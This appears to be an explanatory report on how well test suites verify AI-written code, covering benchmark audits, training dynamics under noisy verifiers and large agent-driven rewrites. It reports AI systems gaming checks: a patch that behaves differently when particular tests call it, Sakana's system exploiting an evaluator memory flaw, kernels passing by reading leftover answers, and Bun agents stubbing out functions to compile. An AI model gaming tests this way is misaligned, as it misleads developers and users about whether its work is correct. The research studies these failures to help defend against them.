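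TestJack refuted 1,545 (34.4%) of 4,487 passing runs on five benchmarks. In one of the refuted runs, the task was to make Navidrome, a music server, keep track of the image files for each album. The description called for a new database column to store them. The model's patch collected the images and referred to the column, but never created it. The benchmark ran only one test, which checked that the images were collected. Navidrome's older tests would have exposed the missing column, but the benchmark had not selected them.

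The rate differed widely among benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Passing runs | Refuted |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% |

Almost two thirds of the runs come from DeepSWE, so the overall 34.4% mostly reflects that benchmark and is not an average for AI-written code. The SWE-Marathon figure is based on only two tasks. Still, the three benchmarks other than SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro use tests that people wrote from scratch, partly to avoid the weaknesses of tests from pull requests. Two of these three have the highest rates. Their tasks are also longer, so a patch can miss more requirements.

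TestJack's main weakness is that a model makes the final decision about what a description requires. To limit the resulting errors, Yao and colleagues blame the description rather than the patch if the description only implies a requirement and most models skip it. In a task about monitoring websites, for example, the reference solution resets a counter to zero before reporting that a site has recovered. All seven patches they audited reported the count first, and the description allowed either order. By this rule, 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks have ambiguous descriptions. The researchers acknowledge that the rule can also excuse real errors. Models may skip a clear requirement because their training never rewarded them for work that no test checked.

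### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI's two audits of 2026 found mostly the opposite error. The first, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), covered 138 tasks that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow, insisting on details of the code that the description never mentioned. One asked for a tool that draws diagrams of programs to take account of type labels in the code. The tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a patch that did the job under another name failed.
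- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide, checking for things that the description had not asked for. In one case the original pull request fixed three bugs in a mathematical function. The task described one of them, and the tests covered all three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

OpenAI chose the audited tasks because a strong model kept failing them, and unfair tests are one reason a strong model fails. The 59.4% is therefore not a false-rejection rate for SWE-bench Verified. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark is flawed even if every task outside the audit is sound.

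Unfair tests also make a pass harder to interpret, because the model may have remembered the project's history rather than worked out the solution. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a setting that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that a particular version of Django might have introduced this setting, a detail it had apparently learned from public release notes. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions from memory.

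OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, but later withdrew the advice. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. On closer review, AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and software engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken overall. In the discussion of *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, someone who reported auditing the whole set estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

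Most of the broken tasks in OpenAI's second audit had tests that were too strict, or descriptions that left out or contradicted what the tests required. Tests that checked too little were the main problem in only 4.1% of tasks according to the agents, and in 9.4% according to the engineers. TestJack refuted 29.2% of passing runs on the same benchmark, but the two methods were suited to finding different errors. OpenAI's filter used the traces of failed attempts, which makes unfair rejections easier to spot than undeserved passes. TestJack examined only passes, so it could not have found any false rejections. Together, the results suggest that the benchmark often rejects correct solutions and often passes incorrect ones.

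### Attacking the tests

Passing patches from ordinary runs show which mistakes models happen to make, but not what a model could get past the tests if it tried to cheat. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured this by asking models to cheat. The attacking model received a task from SWE-bench Verified, its tests and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, and was told to write a patch that passed the tests without fixing the issue. For each patch that passed, another model wrote a script that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and compared the results with the reference solution's. If any result differed, Rajan called the task hackable.

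Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, hacked 11 of 49 tasks, or 22.4%. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8% over three attempts at the whole set. The tests were the same, so the rate depends on the model as much as on the test suite. One patch checked whether either of two particular test functions had called it, and behaved differently only then.

These rates need several qualifications, most of which Rajan supplies. A patch can behave differently from the reference solution and still be correct. Counting only differences on inputs that the issue mentions lowers the rates to 8.2% and 21.8%. A person who read the first attacker's patches found clear hacks on 8 of the 49 tasks, or 16.3%. The attackers had seen part of the reference solution, which a model in training would not see. When Rajan withheld it, Sonnet 5.5's rate dropped to 32.0%. In that version, 31% of the supposed cheats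 were the reference solution itself, since the real fix for a small bug may be the shortest way to pass. The 49 tasks come from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

Rajan then asked whether weak tests had inflated the scores of ordinary models. Across 134 public submissions, the pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap arises because some tasks are easier to pass, since the gap was almost as large, at 27.1 points, for all the tasks on which the attacker could produce any passing patch, honest or not. When Rajan combined the three attacks, a modest effect of hackability remained, with a 1.4% probability of arising by chance.

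The same method works on newer benchmarks. For these, Rajan used a stricter rule, counting a hack only if it failed an additional test that the reference solution passed. Sonnet 5.5 hacked 23 of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2, even though the maintainers had just spent hundreds of hours repairing that benchmark. It hacked 9 of 112 tasks from DeepSWE and 2 of 62 from Terminal-Bench 4.1, which tests work at a computer's command line. An agent given an hour per attempt failed to hack any of 61 scientific tasks. Test suites therefore vary widely in how easy they are to hack, and some withstood nearly all of these attempts.

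But failed attacks do not prove that a verifier is sound. Rajan also took correct answers to 40 of the scientific tasks and damaged them in known ways, such as adding noise or shuffling rows. Five verifiers accepted answers that were clearly wrong, and none of the attacks had found these gaps. One verifier checked only the number of rows in each table and the smallest value, so it gave full marks to a table whose locations had all become "not a number".

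### Wrong patches in training data

The part of Rajan's audit that bears most directly on training concerns patches that nobody had asked a model to fake. The makers of SWE-smith, a collection of training tasks, released 5,016 records of an agent at work, which they had used to train a coding model. They had kept each record because its patch passed the tests. Rajan set aside patches identical to the reference solution and compared one patch per task, in 12 projects, with the reference. The comparison gave a clear result for 873 of them:

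| Result | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves differently from the reference on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Differs on a case that the issue describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| Judged to be a wrong fix | 60 | 6.9% |

In the last step, a model, Claude Opus 5.5, classified 60 of the 169 differences as wrong fixes, 91 as harmless, such as a change in the order of results, and 18 as unclear. In 15 of the harmless cases, the trained model's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference solution did. A second model, which was not shown these verdicts, also labelled 56 of the 60 wrong fixes as wrong, along with another 32 patches. The rate of wrong fixes is between 6.4% and 10.5%, depending on how the two models' verdicts are combined. No person checked the verdicts, but for 55 of the 60 patches Rajan has a test that the reference solution passes and the patch fails, so others can easily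 inspect those cases.

Some of the wrong fixes would matter a lot in real software. One removed a check that a login service was using an encrypted connection. Another loaded only 400 of the 589 language modules it should have made available.

Two other training sets had lower rates. Rajan's reviewing model classified 5.4% of 485 patches from R2E-Gym as wrong, and 2.3% of 384 from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces. In two of the NVIDIA cases, the tests checked only unrelated work from the same pull request, so a patch could earn the reward without addressing the issue.

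### Two counts for one benchmark

Rajan also examined passing patches from DeepSWE's public leaderboard and confirmed that 0.9% were wrong. TestJack refuted 43.5% of passing runs on the same benchmark. The figures differ mainly because the two studies used different methods to decide that a patch was wrong, though their samples also differed.

| | Rajan | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Version of DeepSWE | 1.1, without tasks already fixed or excluded | 1.0 |
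| Sample | 1,344 passing patches from five top models | 2,848 passing runs |
| Search for errors | A script compares the patch with the reference on selected inputs | An agent studies the patch and writes tests for suspected errors |
| Confirmation | Two models and then a stricter model review must all call the patch wrong | One reviewing model must accept the test |
| Confirmed wrong | 12 (0.9%) | 1,240 (43.5%) |

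Rajan's and TestJack's results both show that passing patches often differ from the reference solution, but they give different counts of how many of those differences are errors. Of Rajan's 1,344 patches, 542 (40%, close to TestJack's figure) gave a different answer from the reference solution on a requirement that the task states. Two models, working independently, both judged 47 of those 542 patches wrong. In the final review, 12 of the 47 were confirmed as wrong, 20 were considered harmless and 15 remained uncertain.

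Rajan's 0.9% is best read as a minimum. The method leaves out every case on which the reviewers disagreed, and it can miss errors that the script did not test for. Rajan also ran the new tests for the 12 confirmed errors on every passing patch that leaderboard models had submitted for those eight tasks. The tests rejected 31 of the 437 patches, including 19 that had not gone through review.

The 43.5% that TestJack rejected probably includes patches that a person would accept. A reduced version of the method, which finds a test on one run and reuses it on all runs of the same task, rejected 64.0% of passing DeepSWE runs, but the full audit agreed with only about half of those rejections. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to ambiguous task descriptions. If they are right, small changes in procedure can change the verdict on many patches. Having a group of engineers judge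 a shared sample of these patches would narrow the range of estimates far more than another automated audit.

### What each figure is good for

Rajan's rates of 6.9%, 5.4% and 2.3% are a starting point for estimating what share of rewards in a training set went to wrong programs. They come from patches that passed real filters, but the true rates are probably higher because short probes miss some errors. The attack rates of 22.4% and 57.8% are a poor basis for this estimate because models in ordinary training aren't told to cheat. Those rates are useful for judging how exploitable a suite is if a model does start looking for shortcuts.

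TestJack and SWE-ABS give good reason to doubt small differences in score between models. The SWE-ABS tests changed the position of all 30 agents on the leaderboard. Neither TestJack nor SWE-ABS justifies subtracting a fixed percentage from a new model's score, because the error rate depends on the tasks and on the mistakes the model tends to make. UTBoost's percentages apply only to the tasks where it found weak tests. OpenAI's audits suggest that builders of a new benchmark should expect to discard or rewrite a large share of tasks from old pull requests, but they provide little evidence of how many passes are undeserved.

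These figures count programs that are wrong on some input, whereas the 3/N bound limits how often one program fails in use. The Django patches that mishandle numeric passwords, for example, fail every time for users who have set one and never for anyone else. A hospital deciding whether to rely on a particular program needs to know how often it will fail there, which no benchmark can measure. The hospital would have to run the finished program on a random sample of its own patients' readings and compare the results with answers from a source it already trusts.

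## Coding problems whose answers can be checked almost completely

On some coding problems, automatic checks are so thorough that people can rely on programs that no expert knew how to write. Sorting a list of numbers is a simple example because the goal can be stated exactly in one sentence: return the same numbers in increasing order. Any older sorting program can supply the correct answers for comparison, independently of the new program's author. If the aim is a faster routine, the score is the running time, which is what users care about, so a better score means a better program.

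Coding problems whose answers can be checked almost completely provide the best evidence for test-based rewards. They arise when developers look for new algorithms, rewrite existing programs or tune code for speed.

### New algorithms

In June 2023, Google DeepMind (2023) announced AlphaDev, a system that used reinforcement learning to find sorting routines faster than the ones engineers had refined over decades. The team added them to the LLVM standard C++ library, a collection of ready-made code that millions of developers use (He, 2023). According to *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, sorting with that library became up to 70% faster for short sequences and about 1.7% faster for sequences of more than 250,000 elements. Even the smaller gain matters, because computers run such routines trillions of times a day (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023, *Faster sorting algorithms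 discovered using deep reinforcement learning*).

Testers can check a short sorting routine completely, unlike Dijkstra's multiplication circuit. If a routine only compares numbers and moves them around, it treats (5, 1, 4) the same way as (50, 10, 40), because the numbers are in the same order. Three numbers can be in only 13 orders, counting ties, and five numbers in 541. If the routine correctly sorts one example of each order, it will sort every list of that length.

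AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system from 2025, applies automatic checks to a much wider range of problems. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), the user supplies a description of the problem, a simple first program and an evaluation function. A language model rewrites parts of the program, and the evaluation function runs and scores each new version. The better-scoring versions become the starting points for the next round, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes. AlphaEvolve does not use the scores to retrain the language model, so it is evidence about the strength of the checks more than about training.

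*AlphaResearch* (2025) describes a similar system whose evaluator checks that a solution obeys the rules of the problem and measures how good it is. In one problem, the program has to fit 26 circles into a square without overlaps and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. A few lines of code can confirm that no circles overlap and add up the radii, however the program found the arrangement. The system reached 2.636, against a human record of 2.634 from 2011. The evaluator showed just as reliably that the system fell short on another problem, which involves spacing points evenly. The system scored 12.92 on that problem, where lower scores are better, against a human record of 12.89.

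People still have to choose the problem and write the evaluator. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which used AlphaEvolve for geometry research, warns that the system optimises whatever the evaluator measures. The measurement and the goal are the same in circle packing, but they can differ in some of the applications that *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) lists, such as scheduling work in data centres. A schedule that scores well on a sample of past workloads may do worse on next year's.

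### The matrix multiplication result

Matrix multiplication combines two grids of numbers into a third, and AI models do an enormous amount of it. The schoolbook method takes eight multiplications of single numbers for two 2-by-2 grids. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven (Quanta Magazine, 2021). The saving grows with size, because a program can cut a large grid into quarters, treat each quarter as a single entry and apply the method again. For two grids with 1,024 rows and columns, Strassen's method takes about 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*.

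Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices by applying Strassen's algorithm twice takes 49 multiplications. In 2025, AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers, according to Kasanmascheff in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*.

A computer can check such a method with algebra instead of sample inputs. Each number in the answer is a sum of products, each of one entry from the first grid and one from the second. A checker can expand the method into this form and compare its coefficients with those of the true formula. With 16 entries in each grid and 16 in the answer, there are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 coefficients to compare. If all of them match, the method works for every pair of 4-by-4 grids.

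Theorists also study how quickly the number of operations grows as the grids get larger. Multiplying two n-by-n grids takes about n^3 operations with the schoolbook method and about n^2.81 with Strassen's. By 2024 researchers had brought the exponent down to about 2.371. Progress since 1987 had been slow, and the computer scientist François Le Gall told Quanta Magazine (2024) that improvements were small and extremely difficult to obtain.

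In October 2026 OpenAI lowered the exponent to 2.25, and on 24 November it published a proof that no method can go lower. An unnamed internal model produced both papers. The November proof shows that multiplying two n-by-n grids takes at least half of n^2.25 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. People could use a faster method to compress the calculations that check lists for repeated elements to below a known minimum size.

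These claims cover grids of every size, so comparing coefficients for one size cannot prove them. OpenAI also published a version of the November proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Russian-language report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) explains that the Lean version covers calculations without division, while the paper also allows division. So even with a perfect proof checker, someone has to compare the statement the computer checked with the one people care about.

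The result does not immediately change how fast computers multiply matrices, but it shows that AI can produce machine-checked results on questions that experts had been unable to resolve for decades. It is weaker evidence about test-based training, because the result was checked by a proof rather than by tests and OpenAI has not named the model.

### Old programs as oracles

When developers rewrite a program, they can use the old version's outputs as the right answers. They run both versions on the same inputs and investigate any difference, a method called differential testing. A computer can generate the inputs, so testing a new median function on a million random lists takes little human work. If those lists are a random sample of the ones the program will receive in use, and all the answers agree, the 3/N bound puts the rate of disagreement at no more than about three in a million.

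The old version also determines the correct output in cases the specification doesn't cover. For example, the new median function must return whatever the old one did for an empty list. But differential testing treats the old program's mistakes as correct.

Researchers already derive rewards from old programs. *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to translate programs from C into Rust, a newer language that prevents many memory errors. The verifier first checks that the translation compiles into a runnable program. It then runs tests derived from the original and gives a reward equal to the share that pass. A second, learned reward scores the model's reasoning, because a pass or a fail gives little guidance on how to improve.

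*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends basing the main reward for code translation on the results of running the code whenever tests can compare the original and translated programs. But *Improving Code Translation with Syntax-Guided and Semantic-aware Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that training data for translation often has few tests or none. Running the original program gives the expected output for any input, but someone still has to choose inputs that exercise the code thoroughly.

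### Rewriting a browser engine and Bun

The developers of the Ladybird web browser used AI agents to translate parts of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) reports that the work produced about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks. The two versions had to produce identical output, byte for byte, including the internal instructions they generate from JavaScript. The new version passed 52,898 tests from the standard JavaScript suite and 12,461 of Ladybird's own without breaking anything that had worked before. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running side by side and compared their output on all the JavaScript they ran.

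A person directed that work closely, with hundreds of small prompts, but the agents had more freedom in a much larger rewrite of Bun, a set of tools for running JavaScript outside the browser. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how about 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude at a time translated 535,496 lines from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. The work would have cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner, who created Bun and works at Anthropic, estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

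Bun's test suite was written in TypeScript and did not depend on the language Bun itself was written in, so the agents could use the existing tests unchanged. On one version of Linux, the suite contained 60,624 tests, which made 1,386,826 checks. The new Bun passed the whole suite on all six platforms, and Sumner confirmed that the tests had actually run. Other copies of Claude reviewed each change, looking for reasons it might be wrong.

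Weaker checks had worked less well earlier in the project. When Sumner asked the agents to get the code to compile, they replaced troublesome functions with empty placeholders. He stopped this by changing their instructions.

Even the full suite missed some errors. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, where something that worked in the old version broke in the new one, and all have since been fixed. In one case, a line of Zig both checked a condition and updated a list of files. Its Rust translation looked almost identical, but Rust deletes such checks from the version that users receive, so the update ran only in the version that developers used for debugging. In another, an agent left a placeholder value of 64 where the original used 2,048. This lowered the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

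Nineteen regressions are few for a program of this size, though the count is a minimum because it includes only those noticed by July 2026. Sumner says the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one. Few projects have the two things that Gergely, in *The Pulse*, argues a rewrite like this needs: an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code well.

A perfect score also depends on which tests are used. Bun aims to replace Node.js, an older tool for running JavaScript. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, August 2026) reported that Bun passed 403 of Node.js's 415 tests for one module that handles web traffic, but only 22 of 110 for its debugging module. The agents had reproduced the old Bun very closely, which was never a complete copy of Node.js.

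### A compiler that passes 99% of most suites

Agents can also build a new program against tests that people wrote for older ones. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. The project took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the compiler test suites Carlini tried, and it could build a working version of the Linux operating system for three processor families.

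Linux was hard to use as a test because its many files have to work together. If the finished system did not start, it was hard to tell which file caused the failure, and all 16 agents kept working on the same bug. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established C compiler, as an oracle. A script compiled most of the files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the system then failed, the script moved some of those files back to GCC until it had isolated the fault. Some faults appeared only when two particular files both came from the new compiler, and finding those pairs required another search.

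The remaining faults were serious. One early stage of starting Linux on common desktop processors requires code that fits into 32 kilobytes, but the new compiler produced more than 60, so it used GCC for this stage. The programs it compiled ran more slowly than those GCC compiled with all optimisations turned off. Attempts to add features often broke existing ones. Carlini concluded that a verifier for unsupervised agents has to be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agents will solve the wrong problem.

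In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), an experienced compiler engineer, reviewed the code and saw design choices aimed at passing tests rather than handling C programs in general. He expected the compiler to do poorly on programs outside its test suite and thought its public list of bugs confirmed this. He still considered it real progress, comparable to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. Models have improved greatly since then, so the list of faults is a poor guide to what agents can build now. But even with a better model, passing the tests would not be the same as compiling C programs in general.

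Tests can also leave out a property that matters as much as correct answers, such as speed. Vagabond Research's *Your LLM Doesn't Write Correct Code. It Writes Plausible Code* examined an AI-written imitation of SQLite, a widely used database program. The 576,000 lines of code passed all the project's own tests and could read and write SQLite's files. But a simple lookup test on a table of 100 rows took 1,815 milliseconds, compared with 0.09 for SQLite. The project's tests did not compare the two programs' speed, although SQLite was available as a reference and timing both would have exposed the problem.

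The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a rewrite of STAR, a program that matches short pieces of genetic code to their places in a genome. On a sample of 10,000 pieces from yeast cells, the rewrite gave the same results as the original in 99.815% of cases for one type of data and 99.883% for another. Differential testing can count the disagreements automatically, but a biologist must decide whether they would change a scientific conclusion. The yeast results are also little guide to how often the two programs would disagree on human cells.

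### Speed, and a clock that timed the wrong thing

Speed seems even easier to score than correctness, because a clock can measure it exactly. AI systems are often used to speed up GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on the type of chip that does most of the computing for AI. Each new kernel's answers and running time are compared with those of the original. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) uses this approach for encryption code on Google's AI chips, and AlphaEvolve keeps only correct programs that score among the highest.

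In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its "AI CUDA Engineer" had produced kernels for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming GPUs, that ran 10 to 100 times faster than those in PyTorch, a standard library for AI programs. One user who tried the kernels soon measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*. Another found that Sakana's system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check in a number of cases (Import AI, 2025).

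In a statement that appears in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Sakana confirmed the flaw, said that the system had found other exploits too, apologised and promised to revise its results. The goal was precise and the reference kernels were sound, but the code that compared the generated kernels with the reference kernels was faulty, so the benchmark timed programs that had not done the computation.

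*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes how a kernel can do nothing and still pass. The evaluator first runs the reference kernel, which leaves the right answer in memory. If the new kernel's output occupies the same memory, the evaluator may read the old answer and mark it as correct. Other kernels passed by calling the library code they were supposed to replace.

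The lab has since strengthened its tests and added a guideline for judging whether a claimed speed-up is plausible. Simple arithmetic can rule out some claims. A kernel that has to move 12 gigabytes of data on a chip that can move 3 terabytes a second needs at least 4 milliseconds, so a measured time of 1 millisecond means that either the measurement is wrong or the kernel skipped part of the work. Wafer runs each kernel repeatedly and rejects it if the outputs differ by even one bit, which catches kernels that read leftover data.

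The problem extends beyond one company's evaluator. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* studies thousands of attempts by agents to speed up kernels and other algorithms, and calls reward hacking a central failure mode. It compares the score agents can see with their performance on separate, realistic tasks, because the score can improve while that performance stays the same or gets worse.

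### What ordinary software lacks

Most new software has no reference program, such as an older version, to supply the right answers. An experiment by Anthropic suggests how much this matters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that researchers gave the model Claude Mythos 5 the source code of older programs containing 21 known bugs and asked it to find inputs that triggered them. The grader also had the repaired versions, so it could recognise a success by comparing outputs.

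The model did not have the repaired versions. It found 11 of the 21 bugs when it read the code and tested its suspicions, but none when it relied on fuzzing, a technique that feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs. The bugs made the programs break their own rules without necessarily crashing, so a wrong answer could look like a correct one. When the researchers told the model which rule each bug broke, it found 20 by reading the code, but generated inputs still rarely triggered the bugs, and fuzzing found only one.

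Ordinary software also has no single number to improve. A hospital wants its booking system to be fast, secure, easy to use and easy to update when the rules change. Speeding it up may make it harder to maintain, and the hospital has no formula for how much maintainability to give up for speed. A developer could combine the measurements into one score, but the model would then optimise for whatever weights the developer chose, even if they were wrong.

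Realistic inputs to the booking system are also hard to sample. A computer can generate a million lists of numbers in seconds, and these are realistic enough for testing a sorting routine. But an input to the booking system is a long sequence of events in which patients cancel, two receptionists edit the same record, and the network fails halfway through a payment. Most randomly generated sequences would be ones that no hospital would ever see. Recordings of real use are more realistic, but a new system has none, and once it is running, its users change their behavior in response.

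## What reinforcement learning does with a test suite's errors

Most test suites for ordinary software accept some wrong programs and reject some correct ones. Over thousands of attempts, training may average these mistakes out, or it may teach the model to write the wrong programs that the suite accepts. Researchers have observed both outcomes. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that which one occurs depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find the error and reproduce it.

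### Picking a program that passes

The simplest way to use a test suite involves no learning. A developer asks a model for many programs and keeps one that passes. Let p be the share of the model's programs that are correct, t the rate at which correct programs pass, and f the rate at which wrong ones pass. A share pt of all attempts is correct and passes, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and passes. The share of passing programs that are correct is therefore

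pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

A pass is weaker evidence of correctness on a harder task. Suppose a test suite passes every correct program and 10% of wrong ones. If 10% of the model's programs are correct, 53% of those that pass are correct. On a harder task where only 1% are correct, the figure drops to 9%.

The number of attempts does not appear in the formula, so extra computing makes it more likely that some program will pass without making a passing program more likely to be correct. On the harder task, a million attempts would produce about 109,000 passing programs, of which about 10,000 would be correct. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, credits this limit on resampling to Stroebl and colleagues (2024). Only a better suite or a better model can raise the share of passing programs that are correct. For that share to reach 99% on the harder task, the suite could accept no more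 than about one wrong program in 10,000.

A better model raises p, but it may also raise f, because its remaining mistakes are likely to be subtler. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that judged answers without a reference solution and caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. Nobody has measured whether test suites also lose accuracy in this way as a model trains against them.

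### Random errors and the sign of J

Reinforcement learning repeats this selection many times and updates the model between rounds. If the suite's errors are random, these repeated updates change the outcome. Random here means that every wrong program has the same chance f of passing on each run, whatever is wrong with it, and every correct program has the same chance t.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out where training leads in this case. They analysed GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares each program's reward with the average for its group. The average reward is pt + (1 − p)f. Subtracting it from the reward that each kind of program can expect gives:

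- for a correct program, t − [pt + (1 − p)f] = (1 − p)(t − f)
- for a wrong program, f − [pt + (1 − p)f] = −p(t − f)

Both results depend on the difference t − f, which statisticians call Youden's index, or J. If J is positive, correct programs score above average and wrong ones below it, so training makes correct programs more common. If J is negative, training makes them rarer. If J is zero, the rewards carry no information about correctness and the model drifts.

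The full learning equation is

rate of change of p = η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, and GRPO divides by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards. Both are positive, so only J affects the direction. One factor of p(1 − p) appears because the algorithm learns only by comparing correct programs with wrong ones. The other appears because a small change to the model shifts p most when p is near 1/2.

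A test suite can be too unreliable for choosing a program and still be useful for training. The suite from the previous example has a J of 0.9, but on the harder task 91% of the programs it passes are wrong. It still trains the model in the right direction, because correct programs score higher on average than wrong ones. A correct program always scores 0.891 above the average. A wrong program gets that same score one time in ten and scores 0.109 below the average the other nine times, so its expected score is slightly below the average.

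However, learning on such a task is slow. According to the equation, p rises about 400 times faster when half the programs are correct than when 1% are. If the model never writes a correct program, p stays at zero however long it trains.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They randomly flipped some of a test suite's verdicts, at rates they chose. The model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems before training. The table shows how it did after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs.

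| J | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

Training switches from improving the model to degrading it where the theory predicts. Training with a verifier only slightly worse than chance destroyed almost all of the model's ability, while training with one that rejected 70% of correct programs still improved the model.

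The theory also predicts that, as long as J is positive, noise slows learning but doesn't change the end result. With a J of 0.5, training should take roughly twice as long. The experiment is consistent with this but too short to confirm it, since all the noisy runs were still behind when they stopped. The prediction also assumes that there is no penalty for moving too far from the original model. Developers often add one, and Rad and colleagues show that training then settles at a mixture of correct and wrong programs, with more wrong ones when J is lower.

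Other experiments with random errors mostly agree. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions, and a Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without the flips. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when they flipped 30%, although J was 0.4, which in theory should only slow learning.

### A wrong program that passes every time

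A real test suite runs the same tests each time, so a wrong program that passes once will usually pass again and earn the full reward each time. The average f can be low even if a few wrong programs always pass.

In a hypothetical task, the model writes three kinds of program. At the start of training, 10% are correct, 85% are ordinary wrong programs that always fail the tests, and 5% are wrong programs that always pass, which I will call loophole programs.

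Correct programs are slower than loophole programs, and on a busy computer one in ten of their runs exceeds the time limit, so t is 0.9. About 5.6% of the wrong programs pass, which makes J 0.84, so the suite is good by that measure. The table shows how the mix of the three kinds of program changes under a simple version of the dynamics that Rad and colleagues use, in which programs with above-average rewards become more common. One unit of training multiplies the ratio of programs that always pass to programs that always fail by about 2.7.

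| Units of training | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Loophole | Pass rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 85% | 5% | 14% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 52% | 5% | 43% | 90% | 0.00 |
| 20 | 21% | 0% | 79% | 98% | −0.10 |
| 40 | 4% | 0% | 96% | Nearly 100% | −0.10 |

The pass rate rises throughout training, while the share of correct programs climbs to about half and then falls almost to zero. At each moment, the sign of J still correctly indicates whether that share is rising or falling, but J changes as the model does, because training removes the wrong programs that fail the tests and leaves those that pass. A developer who measured J only before training would have expected steady improvement.

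Training can also favor loophole programs over correct ones when the correct ones always pass. In theory, the two kinds should then keep their original proportions relative to each other. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) explains that if training reaches its optimum under a penalty for departing from the original model, it makes accepted answers more common without changing the mix among them. The selection formula therefore still gives the share of accepted answers that are correct.

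Practical training algorithms depart from this ideal. When two answers earn equal rewards, the more common one tends to increase its lead, because the model produces it more often and training therefore reinforces it more often. Suppose that on a hard task 1% of programs are correct and 5% are loophole programs. J is 0.95, but the loophole programs start out more common and their lead grows until nearly every program passes and the model stops learning.

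### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) directly compared the effects of random and repeatable errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a computer can always calculate the right answer, and deliberately added errors to the verifier. The table shows how often two models answered new sums correctly on the first attempt.

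| Verifier's error | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | OLMo3, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
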